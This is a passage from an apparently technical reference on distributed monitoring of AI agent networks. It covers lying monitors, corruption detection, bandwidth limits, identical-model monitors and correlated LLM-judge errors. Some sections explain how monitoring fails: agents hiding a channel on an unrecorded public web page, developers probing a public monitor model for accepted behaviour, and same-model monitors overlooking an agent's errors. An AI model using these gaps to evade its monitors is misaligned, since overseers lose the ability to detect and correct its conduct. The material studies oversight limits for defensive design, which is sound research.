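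Dishonest monitors can also invent problems. *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults* (Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that can all message one another, though messages may take any length of time to arrive. Each monitor starts with a record of some events, and up to t monitors may lie. The paper proves that the honest monitors can always reconstruct the complete set of events if and only if at least 2t + 1 monitors witness each event. At most t of these witnesses lie, so at least t + 1 report the event honestly, while a false event can have at most t liars reporting it. If monitors can crash but not lie, t + 1 witnesses are enough.

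If up to t monitors may lie, an outsider who receives only their verdicts needs t + 1 matching ones to be sure that at least one is honest. So if even one monitor may lie, the outsider can't tell whether a lone alarm is honest or fabricated. This conflicts with the alarm rule, under which one alarm is enough. An operator could investigate every lone alarm, but then a single dishonest monitor could keep triggering investigations with false alarms.

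Only two monitors observe a handover between two agents, the sender's and the recipient's. If one crashes, the other can still report what happened, but two monitors aren't enough if one might send false reports. For example, if the carrier's monitor reports that the translation firm accepted a task and the firm's monitor reports that it didn't, the other monitors can't tell which report is false, even if they can all communicate directly. A receipt signed by the firm's agent would settle the question, provided that the carrier can't forge it.

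Rodríguez and colleagues cite a case from finance in which too little overlap does measurable harm. In networks such as Chainlink, nodes report outside information to blockchains, and one node at a time collects the reports. A security analysis found that a dishonest collector could shift the reported price of the cryptocurrency Ether by up to 8.47% without leaving a detectable trace.

Monitors could also report on each other. Alon, Mossel and Pemantle (2015), in *Distributed Corruption Detection in Networks*, consider a central agent that collects every node's report on each of its neighbours. Honest nodes always report correctly whether a neighbour is honest, while corrupt nodes can coordinate and report anything. If the network is a strong enough expander, meaning that every sizeable group of nodes has many links to the rest, the agent can identify most of the honest nodes and most of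 the corrupt ones, even if the honest nodes have a majority of only one. In a grid or any other planar network, the agent may be unable to identify a single honest node, even if almost all nodes are honest.

This can happen, for example, in a ring of 100 monitors. Ten evenly spaced monitors are corrupt and divide the others into ten blocks of nine. The monitors in each block vouch for one another, while the monitor at each end of a block and the corrupt monitor next to it accuse each other. One whole block is also corrupt but behaves just like the others, so the reports would be the same whichever block it was. The central agent therefore can't be sure that any particular monitor is honest, although 81 of the 100 are. In a ring of 10,000, the same strategy needs only 199 corrupt monitors, or 2%.

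An overseer of AI agents usually can't choose which agents interact, so it may be more useful to know how many corrupt nodes an existing network can tolerate. *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (2018) studies this question. Both papers assume that honest nodes judge their neighbours correctly, which is a strong assumption for AI monitors. Alon and colleagues leave open what happens if each honest report has a small chance of being wrong.

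### Monitors out of step

The certificate schemes check a network at one moment, whereas monitors of AI agents would have to follow events as they happen. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes decentralised diagnosis, in which several observers each see some of a system's events and exchange no messages. They know all the ways the system can behave but can't see faults directly. The system is codiagnosable for faults if, within a fixed number of steps after any fault, at least one observer can be certain that it has occurred. This is similar to applying the alarm rule at radius 0 over time.

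One of Bollig's examples can be illustrated with an agent that must send a report to either the finance department or the legal department. The fault is that it sends the report to neither. Each department has a monitor that sees only its own inbox. After a fault, each monitor sees an empty inbox but can't rule out that the report went to the other department. Neither can raise an alarm without risking a false one, although their two records together would prove the fault.

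If the agent does send the report, the monitor that receives it can infer that no fault has occurred. The monitors in this example can confirm good behaviour but not detect bad behaviour. Bollig gives another example in which the reverse is true, because every fault leaves a trace that one of the observers sees. A single observer that can do one can always do the other. Algorithms can decide in polynomial time whether a system is codiagnosable, but they need a model of everything the system can do, and nobody has such a model for an AI agent that writes free text.

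Communication would solve the reporting example, but if monitors run at different speeds and may crash, a monitor waiting for a missing record can't tell whether it is late or will never come. *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring* (Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers, 2014) examines monitors that never wait. Each one writes its record to a shared memory, reads whatever the others have written so far, and gives a verdict. Together, the verdicts must show whether the state is good. Distance doesn't matter here because every monitor can read every record in the shared memory.

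The main example is leader election. The state is good if all the records so far name the same leader and include the leader's own record. In the following sequence, each new record changes whether the state is good.

| New record | State so far | New monitor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 names agent 2 as leader | Bad, because agent 2 has no record yet | Orange |
| Agent 2 names itself | Good | Green |
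| Agent 3 names itself | Bad, and no later record can repair it | Red |

The overall state is good if at least one verdict is green and none is red. Agent 1's monitor can't wait for agent 2's, which may have crashed, so it needs a verdict that is right if no more records arrive but that a later green can override. Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that two kinds of verdict are not enough for this property, however an operator combines them.

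The alternation number is the length of the longest such sequence of alternating states, which is 3 for leader election. For every k up to the number of monitors, some property with alternation number k needs at least k different verdicts, and k + 1 verdicts are enough for every property with that alternation number. Some properties that asynchronous monitors might have to check therefore need more than an alarm that is either on or off.

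*Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification*, by Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, extends the result to requirements about sequences of events. For example, every request must receive an acknowledgement, and no acknowledgement may come before its request. With two monitors and two such pairs of events, the four verdicts "satisfied", "violated", "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated" are not enough. A monitor that has seen only an acknowledgement can't report a violation, because the other monitor may have seen the request. For every k, some requirement with alternation number k needs at least k + 1 verdicts, and 2⌈k/2⌉ + 4 are always enough, where ⌈k/2⌉ is k/2 rounded up, so eight are enough when k = 3.

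More verdicts don't help with every requirement. Castañeda and Rodríguez (2025) explain that fully asynchronous monitors can't, in general, detect the real-time order of events. Suppose a manager must approve a payment before an agent makes it, and one monitor records the approval while another records the payment. The monitors may be unable to tell which came first unless the payment includes a reference to the approval.

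## Theorems: when every monitor can talk to every other

The limits so far depend on monitors exchanging messages only along the links between their agents. But monitors are programs on the internet, and an operator could allow each of them to write to any other. In the LOCAL model, this removes every limit that comes from distance. The communication network then has diameter 1, so if each monitor sends its record to all the others, every monitor has all the records after one round. The twelve monitors in the running example would then know whether the chain had closed into a loop.

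The remaining obstacle is the volume of messages. If a million monitors each sent a 10,000-word record to all the others, each would receive about 10 billion words. Several models therefore limit messages to about log n bits, where n is the number of monitors. For a million monitors this is about 20 bits, enough for one identifier. A 10,000-word record would need about 25,000 such messages, so these models are better suited to facts about who dealt with whom than to text.

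| Model | Whom a node can write to in one round | Size of each message |
|---|---|---|
| LOCAL | Its neighbours | Unlimited |
| CONGEST | Its neighbours | About log n bits |
| Congested clique | Every node, with a different message for each | About log n bits |
| Broadcast congested clique | Every node, with the same message for all | About log n bits |
| Hybrid | Its neighbours, and about log n nodes anywhere | Unlimited to neighbours, about log n bits to others |

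### Short messages along the links

*Distributed Verification and Hardness of Distributed Approximation* (Das Sarma, Holzer and colleagues, 2018) examines how short messages limit monitors that can still write only to their neighbours. Each link carries B bits per round in each direction. Some links are marked, for example because a particular task used them, and each monitor knows which of its own agent's links are marked. The monitors must determine whether the marked links have a given property.

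With messages of unlimited size, order D rounds are enough for any property, where D is the diameter. With B bits per link, there are networks on which the monitors need at least order

√(n/(B log n)) + D

rounds to check whether the marked links connect all the nodes, contain a loop, form a bipartite network, or connect two given nodes. The bound also holds for monitors that share random numbers and accept a small probability of error. Das Sarma and colleagues require every node to learn the verdict, but using the alarm rule instead would save at most about D rounds, since an alarm can reach everyone in that time.

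The proof starts from a problem in which Alice and Bob each have a list of k bits and want to know whether both lists have a 1 in the same position. Earlier work had shown that they must exchange on the order of k bits, even if they can make random choices.

Alice and Bob can encode their problem in a network of 15,600 parallel rows, each with 64 nodes. A binary tree sits above the rows, with one leaf for each of the 64 columns, and each leaf has a link to every node in its column. The network has about a million nodes but a diameter of only 14. Alice controls the leftmost leaf and Bob the rightmost. All links within the rows and the tree are marked. Alice also marks her leaf's link to a row if her list has a 1 in that row's position, and Bob does the same at his end. The marked links contain a loop exactly when some row is marked at both ends, so checking for a loop solves Alice and Bob's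 problem.

Alice can simulate the left side of the network if she drops one more column from her simulation each round, because information from the right moves along the rows only one column per round. Information can also cross the network quickly through the tree, but the tree has few links, so Alice and Bob each need to send the other at most 12 tree messages per round. With 20-bit messages, that is 480 bits per round, so exchanging 15,600 bits takes more than 32 rounds. By then, information could have crossed half the network along the rows, and the simulation no longer works. Deterministic monitors therefore need about 30 rounds on this network, compared with 14 if messages had no size limit.

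The general bound comes from balancing the length of the rows against their number. For a billion nodes it is about 1,000 rounds, if we ignore the constant factor. Known algorithms take on the order of √n log* n + D rounds to solve almost all of these problems when B is about log n. Networks with a very small diameter have weaker lower bounds, of order (n/B)^(1/3) for diameter 4 and (n/B)^(1/4) for diameter 3.

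For AI monitors, 20 bits per round is an unrealistically tight limit. If each link could carry a megabyte per round, the square-root term would be less than 1 for a million agents, and only the diameter would matter. The bound is more relevant if the operator limits how much monitors can send each other, perhaps to protect the companies' records.

### Building a tree and checking one

Checking whether marked links form a spanning tree can take longer than building one. To build a tree, one monitor acts as the root and sends one bit to its neighbours. Every other monitor takes the first neighbour it hears from as its parent and passes the bit on, so the tree is complete after order D rounds. Das Sarma and colleagues prove that on some networks, deterministic monitors need order √(n/(B log n)) + D rounds to check whether the marked links form a spanning tree.

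This reverses the pattern in the LOCAL model, where checking a colouring takes one round and finding one takes longer. Monitors that build their own tree can choose one with short routes, but monitors that check a given tree cannot choose its routes, which may run the whole length of the rows.

The difference disappears if the monitors store the spanning-tree certificates from an earlier section while building the tree, because they can then check the tree later by sending each neighbour three short messages.

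### The congested clique

In the congested clique, each monitor can send a short message to every other monitor in each round. The interaction graph they examine can still have any shape, and each monitor starts with a list of its own agent's contacts. Pemmaraju and Sardeshmukh (2019) explain in *Minimum-weight Spanning Tree Construction in O(log log log n) Rounds* that congestion is the only source of difficulty, because all information is at most one link away.

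If agents have few contacts, one monitor can collect the whole graph. A million monitors with ten contacts each could send their lists to a coordinator in ten rounds, one identifier per round. *Adding a referee to an interconnection network* (2010) points out that, when the number of links per node has a fixed limit, a single message of order log n bits from each node is enough for a central referee to reconstruct the network. It also notes that the messages need not arrive at the same time, because the referee can wait for all of them.

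When agents have many contacts, the whole graph is too large for one monitor to receive, so the monitors must first discard links that don't affect the result. Much of the research concerns the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes. *A Deterministic Algorithm for the MST Problem in Constant Rounds of Congested Clique* (Nowicki, 2019) builds on a method by Janne Korhonen.

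Suppose each of a million agents deals with all the others, which makes 500 billion weighted links. The monitors divide the agents into 1,000 groups of 1,000. For every pair of groups, one monitor collects the links between them, at most a million, and discards any link that is the heaviest on some loop. Such a link can't be in the minimum spanning tree, because the rest of the loop connects its two ends through lighter links. Other monitors do the same within each group, which leaves at most about a billion links. Repeating the step with 32 larger groups leaves about 32 million, and a third step with six groups leaves about 6 million, which one monitor can collect in a few rounds.

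The number of steps in this method grows like log log n. In *MST in O(1) Rounds of Congested Clique*, Jurdziński and Nowicki (2017) gave the first constant-round algorithm, which uses random samples of the links. Nowicki later reached a constant number of rounds without randomness. The 2017 algorithm also leads to constant-round checks for loops, bipartiteness, and whether two nodes are connected. Das Sarma and colleagues proved that checking these properties can require order √(n/(B log n)) rounds when nodes send short messages along the links.

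A constant number of rounds need not be small. The algorithms rely on a routing procedure that delivers all messages if no node sends or receives more than order n of them. Robinson (2022), in *What Can We Compute in a Single Round of the Congested Clique?*, notes that this procedure alone takes 16 rounds. He also proves that finding a minimum spanning tree in one round requires messages of order log³ n bits, even with shared randomness. Ignoring constants, this is about 8,000 bits for a million nodes, so an algorithm limited to 20-bit messages needs at least two rounds.

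Messages of that size also let a central collector determine in one round whether a network is connected. Each monitor makes a list with an entry for every possible link in the network. The entry is +1 or −1 if its agent has that link, with opposite signs at the two ends, and 0 otherwise. If the lists for a group of agents are added up, links within the group cancel out and only links that leave it remain. The monitors send short random summaries of these lists, which the collector can add up in the same way to find a link out of each group. It then merges the groups that these links connect and repeats this about log n times, using a new summary of order log² n bits each time. The method works only if all monitors use the same random numbers.

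### Why stronger lower bounds are hard to prove

The argument about Alice and Bob depends on a narrow tree, and the congested clique has no such bottleneck. *On the Power of the Congested Clique Model* (Drucker, Kuhn and Oshman, 2014) shows that proving lower bounds in this model would settle difficult questions about circuits.

When every node can message every other, the nodes can simulate a circuit one layer at a time. A threshold gate, for example, outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. If many nodes hold its inputs, each can count its own 1s and send the count in about log n bits to the node responsible for the gate. Each layer takes a constant number of rounds, so a problem that needs many rounds can't have a shallow circuit with few wires. Even a lower bound of order log log n rounds for a specific problem would improve on the best results known for threshold circuits.

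In the congested clique, if each node starts with n bits and messages carry b bits, n/b rounds are enough for one node to learn everything. A counting argument shows that some problems need almost that many rounds, but it doesn't identify any of them, so the lack of a proven lower bound for an AI monitoring task in this model is weak evidence that the task is easy. *Towards a complexity theory for the congested clique* (Korhonen and Suomela, 2017) extends this kind of argument and also defines a version of the model with certificates, similar to the class NP.

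More is known about the broadcast version, where each node must send the same message to every other node. If we divide the nodes into two halves, only order nb different bits can cross between them per round, compared with order n²b when a node can send different messages to different nodes. Drucker and colleagues use this bottleneck to prove that finding certain small patterns of links takes a number of rounds that grows like a power of n. A shared log for monitors would therefore be less powerful than private messages of the same size.

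### A thin channel to everyone

It may be more plausible that companies share detailed records with business partners but only short notices with everyone else. *Shortest Paths in a Hybrid Network Model* (Augustine, Kuhn and colleagues, 2019) studies networks of this kind, in which each node can send unlimited messages to its neighbours and about log n short messages to nodes anywhere.

Suppose a million monitors in a row each have one short message for all the others. Sending the messages only along the row takes 999,999 rounds. Sending them only through the global channel takes about 50,000 rounds, because each monitor receives 20 messages per round. Augustine and colleagues combine the two by scattering the messages at random through the global channel and then letting each monitor collect them from its neighbourhood. For k messages that start at different monitors, this takes order √k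 rounds, apart from logarithmic factors, so about 1,000 in the example.

Chang, Leitersdorf and colleagues show in *Universally Optimal Information Dissemination and Shortest Paths in the HYBRID Distributed Model* (2023) how the time depends on the network. They define a network's neighbourhood quality as, roughly, the distance t a node must reach before the nodes within t hops of it can together receive k messages through the global channel in about t rounds. This distance is at most √k and can be much smaller where neighbourhoods grow quickly. They prove that it is the best possible number of rounds on every network, again apart from logarithmic factors.

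Monitors can detect a closed loop with very little global communication. Each monitor starts with the identifier of the agent that received the task from its own agent. It asks that agent's monitor for the next identifier, which takes it two handovers ahead. It then asks the monitor there for the agent two further ahead, and keeps doubling the distance in this way. Programmers call this pointer jumping. After four such steps, every monitor in a chain of twelve has reached the end. If the twelve agents form a loop instead, no monitor reaches an end, so all twelve can raise an alarm.

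Each step takes two rounds, one for questions and one for answers, and no monitor has to answer more than one question at a time. A million agents need 20 steps, or 40 rounds. The monitors must know an upper limit on the chain's length, but they don't need certificates or a coordinator.

### Bounds for language-model agents

All of these models allow unlimited computation at each node, whereas a language model has to read its input and reason through it. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) takes this into account. It divides an input of length N equally among w agents, each based on a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The transformer is simplified so that each attention head reads from only one position at a time. At each step, an agent can either write one token of its reasoning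 or send one token to other agents.

The table gives their bounds for three tasks. The monitoring examples are inferences and do not come from the paper.

| Task | Monitoring example | Steps, one after another | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: find one fact | Which agent sent out this password? | Constant | Constant |
| State tracking: follow a series of changes | Is a safety switch on after many agents have flipped it? | Order N/w + log w | Order w |
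| Multi-hop question: look up k facts in turn | Who was k handovers before this agent? | Order k | Order k |

In recall, every agent searches its own part of the input, and the one that finds the answer reports it. In state tracking, each agent works out the combined effect of its own part, and the agents then merge their results in pairs. With 1,024 flips and 32 agents, this takes about 37 steps instead of 1,024, ignoring constants. The total work doesn't fall, because finding whether the number of flips is odd or even always takes order N steps across all agents.

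More agents don't help with multi-hop questions in the worst case, because each answer determines what to look up next, and any agent may hold that next piece of information. Monitors can trace a delegation chain faster because each record names the next agent. They know whom to ask, so they can all use pointer jumping at once, though this requires more messages.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that majority voting can require far more agents than communication does. If every agent reads the whole input, reasons for order log N steps and votes on whether the number of flips is odd, the number of agents must grow exponentially in some power of N. If the agents merge their results instead, N agents are enough for the same number of steps. This suggests that an operator can't always replace communication between monitors with more voters.

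In tests with Llama 3.3, a model released in 2024, the merging method was consistently more accurate than voting on the odd-or-even task. Step-by-step lookup generally beat voting on multi-hop questions, though voting sometimes did better when there were only four hops.

### Channels that only the agents can see

Monitors can talk freely over a network separate from the one that links the agents they watch. *Distributed Monitoring of Network Properties* (Gmyr, Hinnenthal and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between an external network, which the monitors observe but do not control, and an internal network, which they control completely. The monitors can track the external network's number of links, its bipartiteness and the weight of its minimum spanning tree far more efficiently by using the internal network than by using the external network alone. But if a link is missing from the monitors'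 records, faster communication between them won't reveal it.

Suppose twelve agents are bidding for a contract. Agents 1 to 6 work for one group of companies and agents 7 to 12 for a rival group, and the two groups must not exchange information. Every recorded link joins two agents in the same group. The one-bit certificates from an earlier section therefore work. They mark agents 1 to 6, and no recorded link leads from a marked agent to an unmarked one, so no monitor raises an alarm.

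Now suppose agents 3 and 9 leave messages for each other on a public web page that neither monitor records. A route then exists between any two agents in the two groups. If the agents otherwise behave as before, all twelve records are the same as without the hidden channel. The monitors' messages and verdicts depend only on these records, their certificates and their coin tosses, so the monitors can't tell the two situations apart.

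This argument is similar to the one about the loop, but it doesn't depend on the radius. It holds even if all twelve monitors pool their records or send them to a central observer. Coin tosses don't help either, because the probability of an alarm is the same with and without the hidden channel. If the monitors raise false alarms in 1% of innocent cases, they also detect the hidden channel only 1% of the time.

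Even checks that need no certificates, such as the check for neighbours that share an auditor, are no longer guaranteed to work. If agents 3 and 9 share an auditor, their monitors will accept the assignment because they have no record that the two agents are neighbours.

Some conclusions hold even when some links are hidden. If the recorded links connect all the agents, hidden links can't disconnect them. If the records show a route between the two groups, the alarm is still justified. But hidden links undermine findings that something is absent, such as a loop, a route or a conflict between neighbours.

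To go undetected, a channel must also be missed by the monitors at both ends. Das Sarma and colleagues assume that the two nodes on a link agree about whether it is marked, and note that one round is enough to check this. If only agent 3's monitor recorded its messages to agent 9, comparing the two monitors' records would reveal the discrepancy. This check misses the web page because neither monitor treats it as a contact. To restore the guarantee, the operator would have to record such shared pages as links or prevent the agents from using them.

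## When all monitors run the same model: theorems and measurements

Companies that never share records may still buy the same language model, so monitors across a network could be copies of one another. This does not change what deterministic monitors can check. In the LOCAL model, every node already runs the same program, and a mix of programs would not help. The closed-loop proof compares each monitor's output in the loop with its own output in a chain where it has the same view, so the proof would work even if the twelve monitors all ran different programs.

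Monitors that run the same model may also have nothing to distinguish them when they need to take different roles, and they may make the same random choices and the same mistakes.

### Identical monitors without identifiers

Suppose twelve identical monitors in a ring must choose one of themselves as investigator. They have no identifiers, their inputs are the same, and their program is deterministic. All twelve start in the same state, so in the first round they send and receive the same messages, do the same computation, and end in the same state again. This repeats in every round, so if one monitor ever declares itself the investigator, all twelve do. In *Leader election*, Aspnes credits the result to Dana Angluin, who published it in 1980.

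Knowing n doesn't help, and neither does letting every monitor write to every other. The textbook chapter *Leader Election* lists the complete graph, where all nodes are neighbours, among the symmetric networks. In a star, by contrast, the centre node has more links than the others and can become the leader.

Any difference between the monitors can break the tie. If each of the twelve draws its own random number between 1 and a million, the chance that any two match is below 0.01%, and the monitor with the highest number can investigate. Real monitors also have network addresses, which can serve as identifiers if the program uses them.

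Checking tasks rarely require monitors to differ. Fraigniaud and colleagues proved that identifiers add nothing when nodes have certificates that don't depend on those identifiers. *Node Labels in Local Decision* (2015) shows that, without certificates, labels can replace identifiers if they reveal enough about the number of nodes.

### A random string that every monitor can read

Copies of a model that start from the same random seed have something close to shared randomness, a single random string that every monitor can read. A shared string can't break a tie, because every monitor reads the same bits, but it can help distant monitors agree.

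In *Shared Randomness Helps with Local Distributed Problems*, Balliu, Ghaffari and colleagues constructed the first locally checkable labelling problem for which shared randomness helps. Stated for monitors, the problem places n of them in a square grid, with an input bit at the right-hand end of each row. All monitors in a row must output the same bit, and in at least one row that bit must equal the row's input. Extra nodes provide short routes along the columns but not along the rows.

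If the monitors share a random string, those in row 1 all output its first bit, those in row 2 its second, and so on. Each row matches its input with probability one half, so with 20 rows the chance that none matches is about one in a million. This takes order log n rounds, partly because the monitors have to work out which row they are in. If each monitor has only its own coins, they need order √n rounds, because a row's bit has to travel along the row. Fixing the bits in the program wouldn't help, since the inputs might all be the opposite. For a million monitors, ignoring constants, a shared string reduces the number of rounds from about 1,000 to about 20. The paper describes the problem as artificial and conjectures that any labelling problem where a shared string helps must be somewhat artificial too.

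The advantage also depends on keeping the string secret until the inputs are fixed. In *Shared Randomness in Locally Checkable Problems*, Hadad and Naor (2025) consider an adversary who reads the string first and sets every input to the opposite bit. The strategy then fails in every row, and they show that the task can again take order √n rounds. This can also happen by accident if monitors reuse a string and the results of one computation influence the inputs of the next. For some other problems, a published string still helps against an adversary with limited computing power, if certain computational problems are hard.

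A publicly available model is like a random string that everyone has read in advance, because an agent's developer could run a copy of the monitor and search for behaviour that it accepts. Drawing a new seed after the agents have acted would make the monitor's random choices unpredictable again, but it wouldn't remove blind spots that the model has under every seed.

### Correlation carries no news

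Quantum physics allows stronger correlations than a shared random string does, as a three-player game shows. Each player receives a bit and answers with a bit, and the number of 1s among the three bits received is always even. The players win if the number of 1s among their answers is even when all three received 0, and odd otherwise. If they can't communicate, they win for at most three of the four possible inputs, even with a shared random string, but they can win every time if they share entangled particles. Each player's answer, taken alone, is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the other two received, so no player learns anything about the others' bits.

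Correlations of this kind are called non-signalling. In a network, the joint behaviour of any group of nodes stays the same when something changes too far away for a message to have reached them. Shared strings, quantum links and similarities that come from running the same model all satisfy this condition. Two distant copies may both output "halt" because they have similar records, but neither output can depend on something that only the other copy has seen. A limit that holds for all non-signalling behaviour therefore holds for monitors that share a model, a seed and training.

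One such limit covers linear programs, optimisation problems with numerical outputs and linear constraints. Balliu, Coupette and colleagues proved in *New Limits on Distributed Quantum Advantage* that correlation never helps with them. In the fractional version of vertex cover, for example, each monitor joins the cover to a degree between 0 and 1, and the degrees at the two ends of every link must add up to at least 1. If correlated monitors would produce a random solution, each can instead output the average of what it would have produced, which it can compute from its own view. An average of valid solutions is also valid, and its size is the average of their sizes. Deterministic monitors therefore do equally well in the same number of rounds. The lower bound by Kuhn and colleagues for vertex cover also applies to fractional covers, so it holds however the monitors are correlated.

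Correlation can speed up some labelling problems. The first example, from *Distributed Quantum Advantage in Locally Checkable Labeling Problems* (Balliu, Casagrande and colleagues, 2025), links many copies of the three-player game so that the answers in one game become the inputs to the next. Ordinary nodes have to play the games in sequence, but quantum nodes can share out entangled particles for all the games at once and then play without further messages. The gain is small, since quantum nodes take order log n rounds and ordinary nodes take at least order log n × (log log n)^0.99, or about four times as many for a million nodes if we ignore constants. The paper also proves that any labelling problem that takes T rounds with quantum links takes at most order √(nT) rounds without them, up to logarithmic factors. A problem that needs order n rounds on ordinary networks therefore needs almost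 as many on quantum ones.

In September 2026, *Quantum Advantage for Distributed Symmetry Breaking* (Flin, Li and Suomela, 2026) gave a much more natural example by showing that quantum nodes can three-colour a ring of any size in four rounds, with a very small chance of failure. Every locally checkable labelling that takes order log* n rounds on an ordinary network takes a constant number on a quantum one. This answered a question open since 2009, but the saving is modest, since the ordinary algorithm described earlier takes only seven rounds for a ring of a million monitors.

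Quantum links have not made problems that require a view of the whole network easier. *No Distributed Quantum Advantage for 3-Coloring Rooted Trees and 2-Coloring Even Cycles* (2026) rules out a quantum advantage for colouring an even ring with two colours. *Superlogarithmic Gap Result for LCLs on Trees in Quantum-LOCAL* (2026) reports that a labelling problem that needs order n rounds on trees still needs order n rounds with quantum links.

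Quantum certificates can be much shorter than ordinary ones for some properties. In *Quantum Advantage in Local Certification of Graph Properties*, Jauregui and Miyamoto (2026) built a family of networks in which two trees each encode a string, and the monitors must confirm that the strings match. Certificates of order log n quantum bits are enough, while ordinary ones need at least order n/log² n bits. For a million nodes, that is roughly 20 quantum bits against 2,500 ordinary bits. For symmetric networks, quantum certificates reduce the size from order n² to order n^(5/3) × (log n)^(7/3), but at a million nodes the logarithmic factor is about 1,000, which would cancel the gain.

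### What correlated alarms cost

In the randomised check for a second leader, a leader's monitor stays silent with probability p. At p = 0.9, two independent monitors catch the violation 19% of the time, but two whose alarms always coincide catch it only 10% of the time. For alarms with correlation ρ, the detection rate is

q = (1 − p)(1 + p − ρp),

which is 19% minus ρ times 9% when p = 0.9. This calculation and the others under this heading are original to this reference.

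The loss grows with the number of violations. Ten leaders trigger at least one alarm 65% of the time if the monitors are independent, but only 10% of the time if their alarms coincide. With 100 leaders and p = 0.99, as in the earlier example of a faulty update, full correlation reduces the probability of detection from 63% to 1%.

Correlation also makes false alarms coincide, so fewer good states trigger one. Suppose 1,000 monitors each raise a false alarm in 0.1% of good states. If their errors are independent, at least one monitor raises a false alarm in 63% of good states, which makes the alarm rule almost unusable. If their errors coincide completely, the rate is only 0.1%. An operator with many monitors might therefore prefer some correlation, depending on how harmful false alarms are compared with missed violations.

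Monitors could also use a shared string to make it rare for two leaders' monitors to raise an alarm together. With only two possible leaders, this increases detection from 19% to 20%. In a large network, it makes almost no difference. Suppose any of 1,000 agents might be a leader, and the string selects each monitor with probability 10% to raise an alarm if its agent is one. If the string always selects exactly 100 monitors, it selects 4,950 pairs. If the number varies around an average of 100, the average number of pairs is higher. Since there are 499,500 pairs in total, some pair is selected together at least 0.99% of the time. If that pair's agents are the leaders, the monitors catch them at most 19.01% of the time.

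No correlation of any kind makes the closed loop easier to detect. The earlier argument assumed that distant monitors toss separate coins, but another one works without this assumption. Suppose monitors with radius r detect a loop of n agents with probability q. Cutting one of the n handovers at random turns the loop into a chain. Only the 2r + 2 monitors nearest the cut can notice, and the rest behave jointly as they did before. Whenever the loop triggers an alarm, the monitor that raised it is near the random cut with probability (2r + 2)/n. Averaged over all cuts, the chains therefore produce false alarms with probability at least

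q × (1 − (2r + 2)/n).

If monitors with radius 2 raise a false alarm in at most 1% of chains, they detect a loop of 112 agents at most 1.06% of the time, even with quantum links.

### How often language models err together

Measurements place language models well between independence and full correlation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In the main dataset, the models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

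effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation),

where k is the number of judges. Nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

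The alarm rule needs only one monitor to notice a problem, so the more relevant figure is how often all nine judges were wrong together, which was on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, multiplying the nine error rates would predict 0.04 such items, and Kohli found that allowing for the items' difficulty still predicted less than one. The comparison with monitoring is loose. People often disagreed about these items, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that the models share. The judges also all saw the same item, while monitors in a network mostly see different records. Shared errors should matter most when two monitors record the same handover, or when many agents misbehave in the same way.

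Using models from different suppliers helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, tested 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. The average correlation between their errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and the 21 judges together were worth about 2.6 independent votes. If alarms were as correlated as these errors, two monitors in the one-leader check with p = 0.9 would catch a violation 14% of the time if their models came from the same family and 16% if they came from different families.

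*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Two models were more likely to agree on a wrong answer if they shared a developer or a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed.

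Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. With 20 firms and purely random rankings, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of this increase is legitimate, since some applicants really are a poor fit, but 20 separate decisions may give little protection to someone whom most models rate badly.

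Errors shared between a monitor and the agent it monitors may be more harmful than errors shared between monitors. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks wrong answers as correct when it would have given them itself. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's developer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this more directly. Their similarity score is

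(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. Nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models to difficult exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. The judges' marks rose with the similarity between judge and model, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this was because better models resemble good judges, but a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

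This suggests that a company should not build a monitor on the same model as the agent it watches. If the agent wrongly judges an action to be acceptable, a copy of it is likely to make the same judgement. But the experiments used questions with known answers and models that were not trying to deceive anyone, so they don't show how often a monitor would overlook misconduct. Goel and colleagues also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. The best models are now much more capable than any in their study or in Kim and colleagues', so their errors may overlap more.

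### Copies that coordinate without messages

Agreement between copies is useful when monitors must make compatible choices without communicating. The theory predicts that identical copies will easily make the same choice but have difficulty making different ones, unless something distinguishes them.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested this with 13 models in about 53,000 single-round games. Each copy knew that the other players ran the same model, but could not send messages or see earlier games. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best. A score of 0 matched the worst of the game's symmetric equilibria, in which all players follow the same strategy and no player gains by changing strategy alone. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best result in five of seven types of game. Most of the smaller open-weight models did reasonably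 well when both players gained by making the same choice, but several scored below −0.5 when they had to make different choices. When the open-weight models played in teams of four to six agents with three options, nearly all the scores were below 0.

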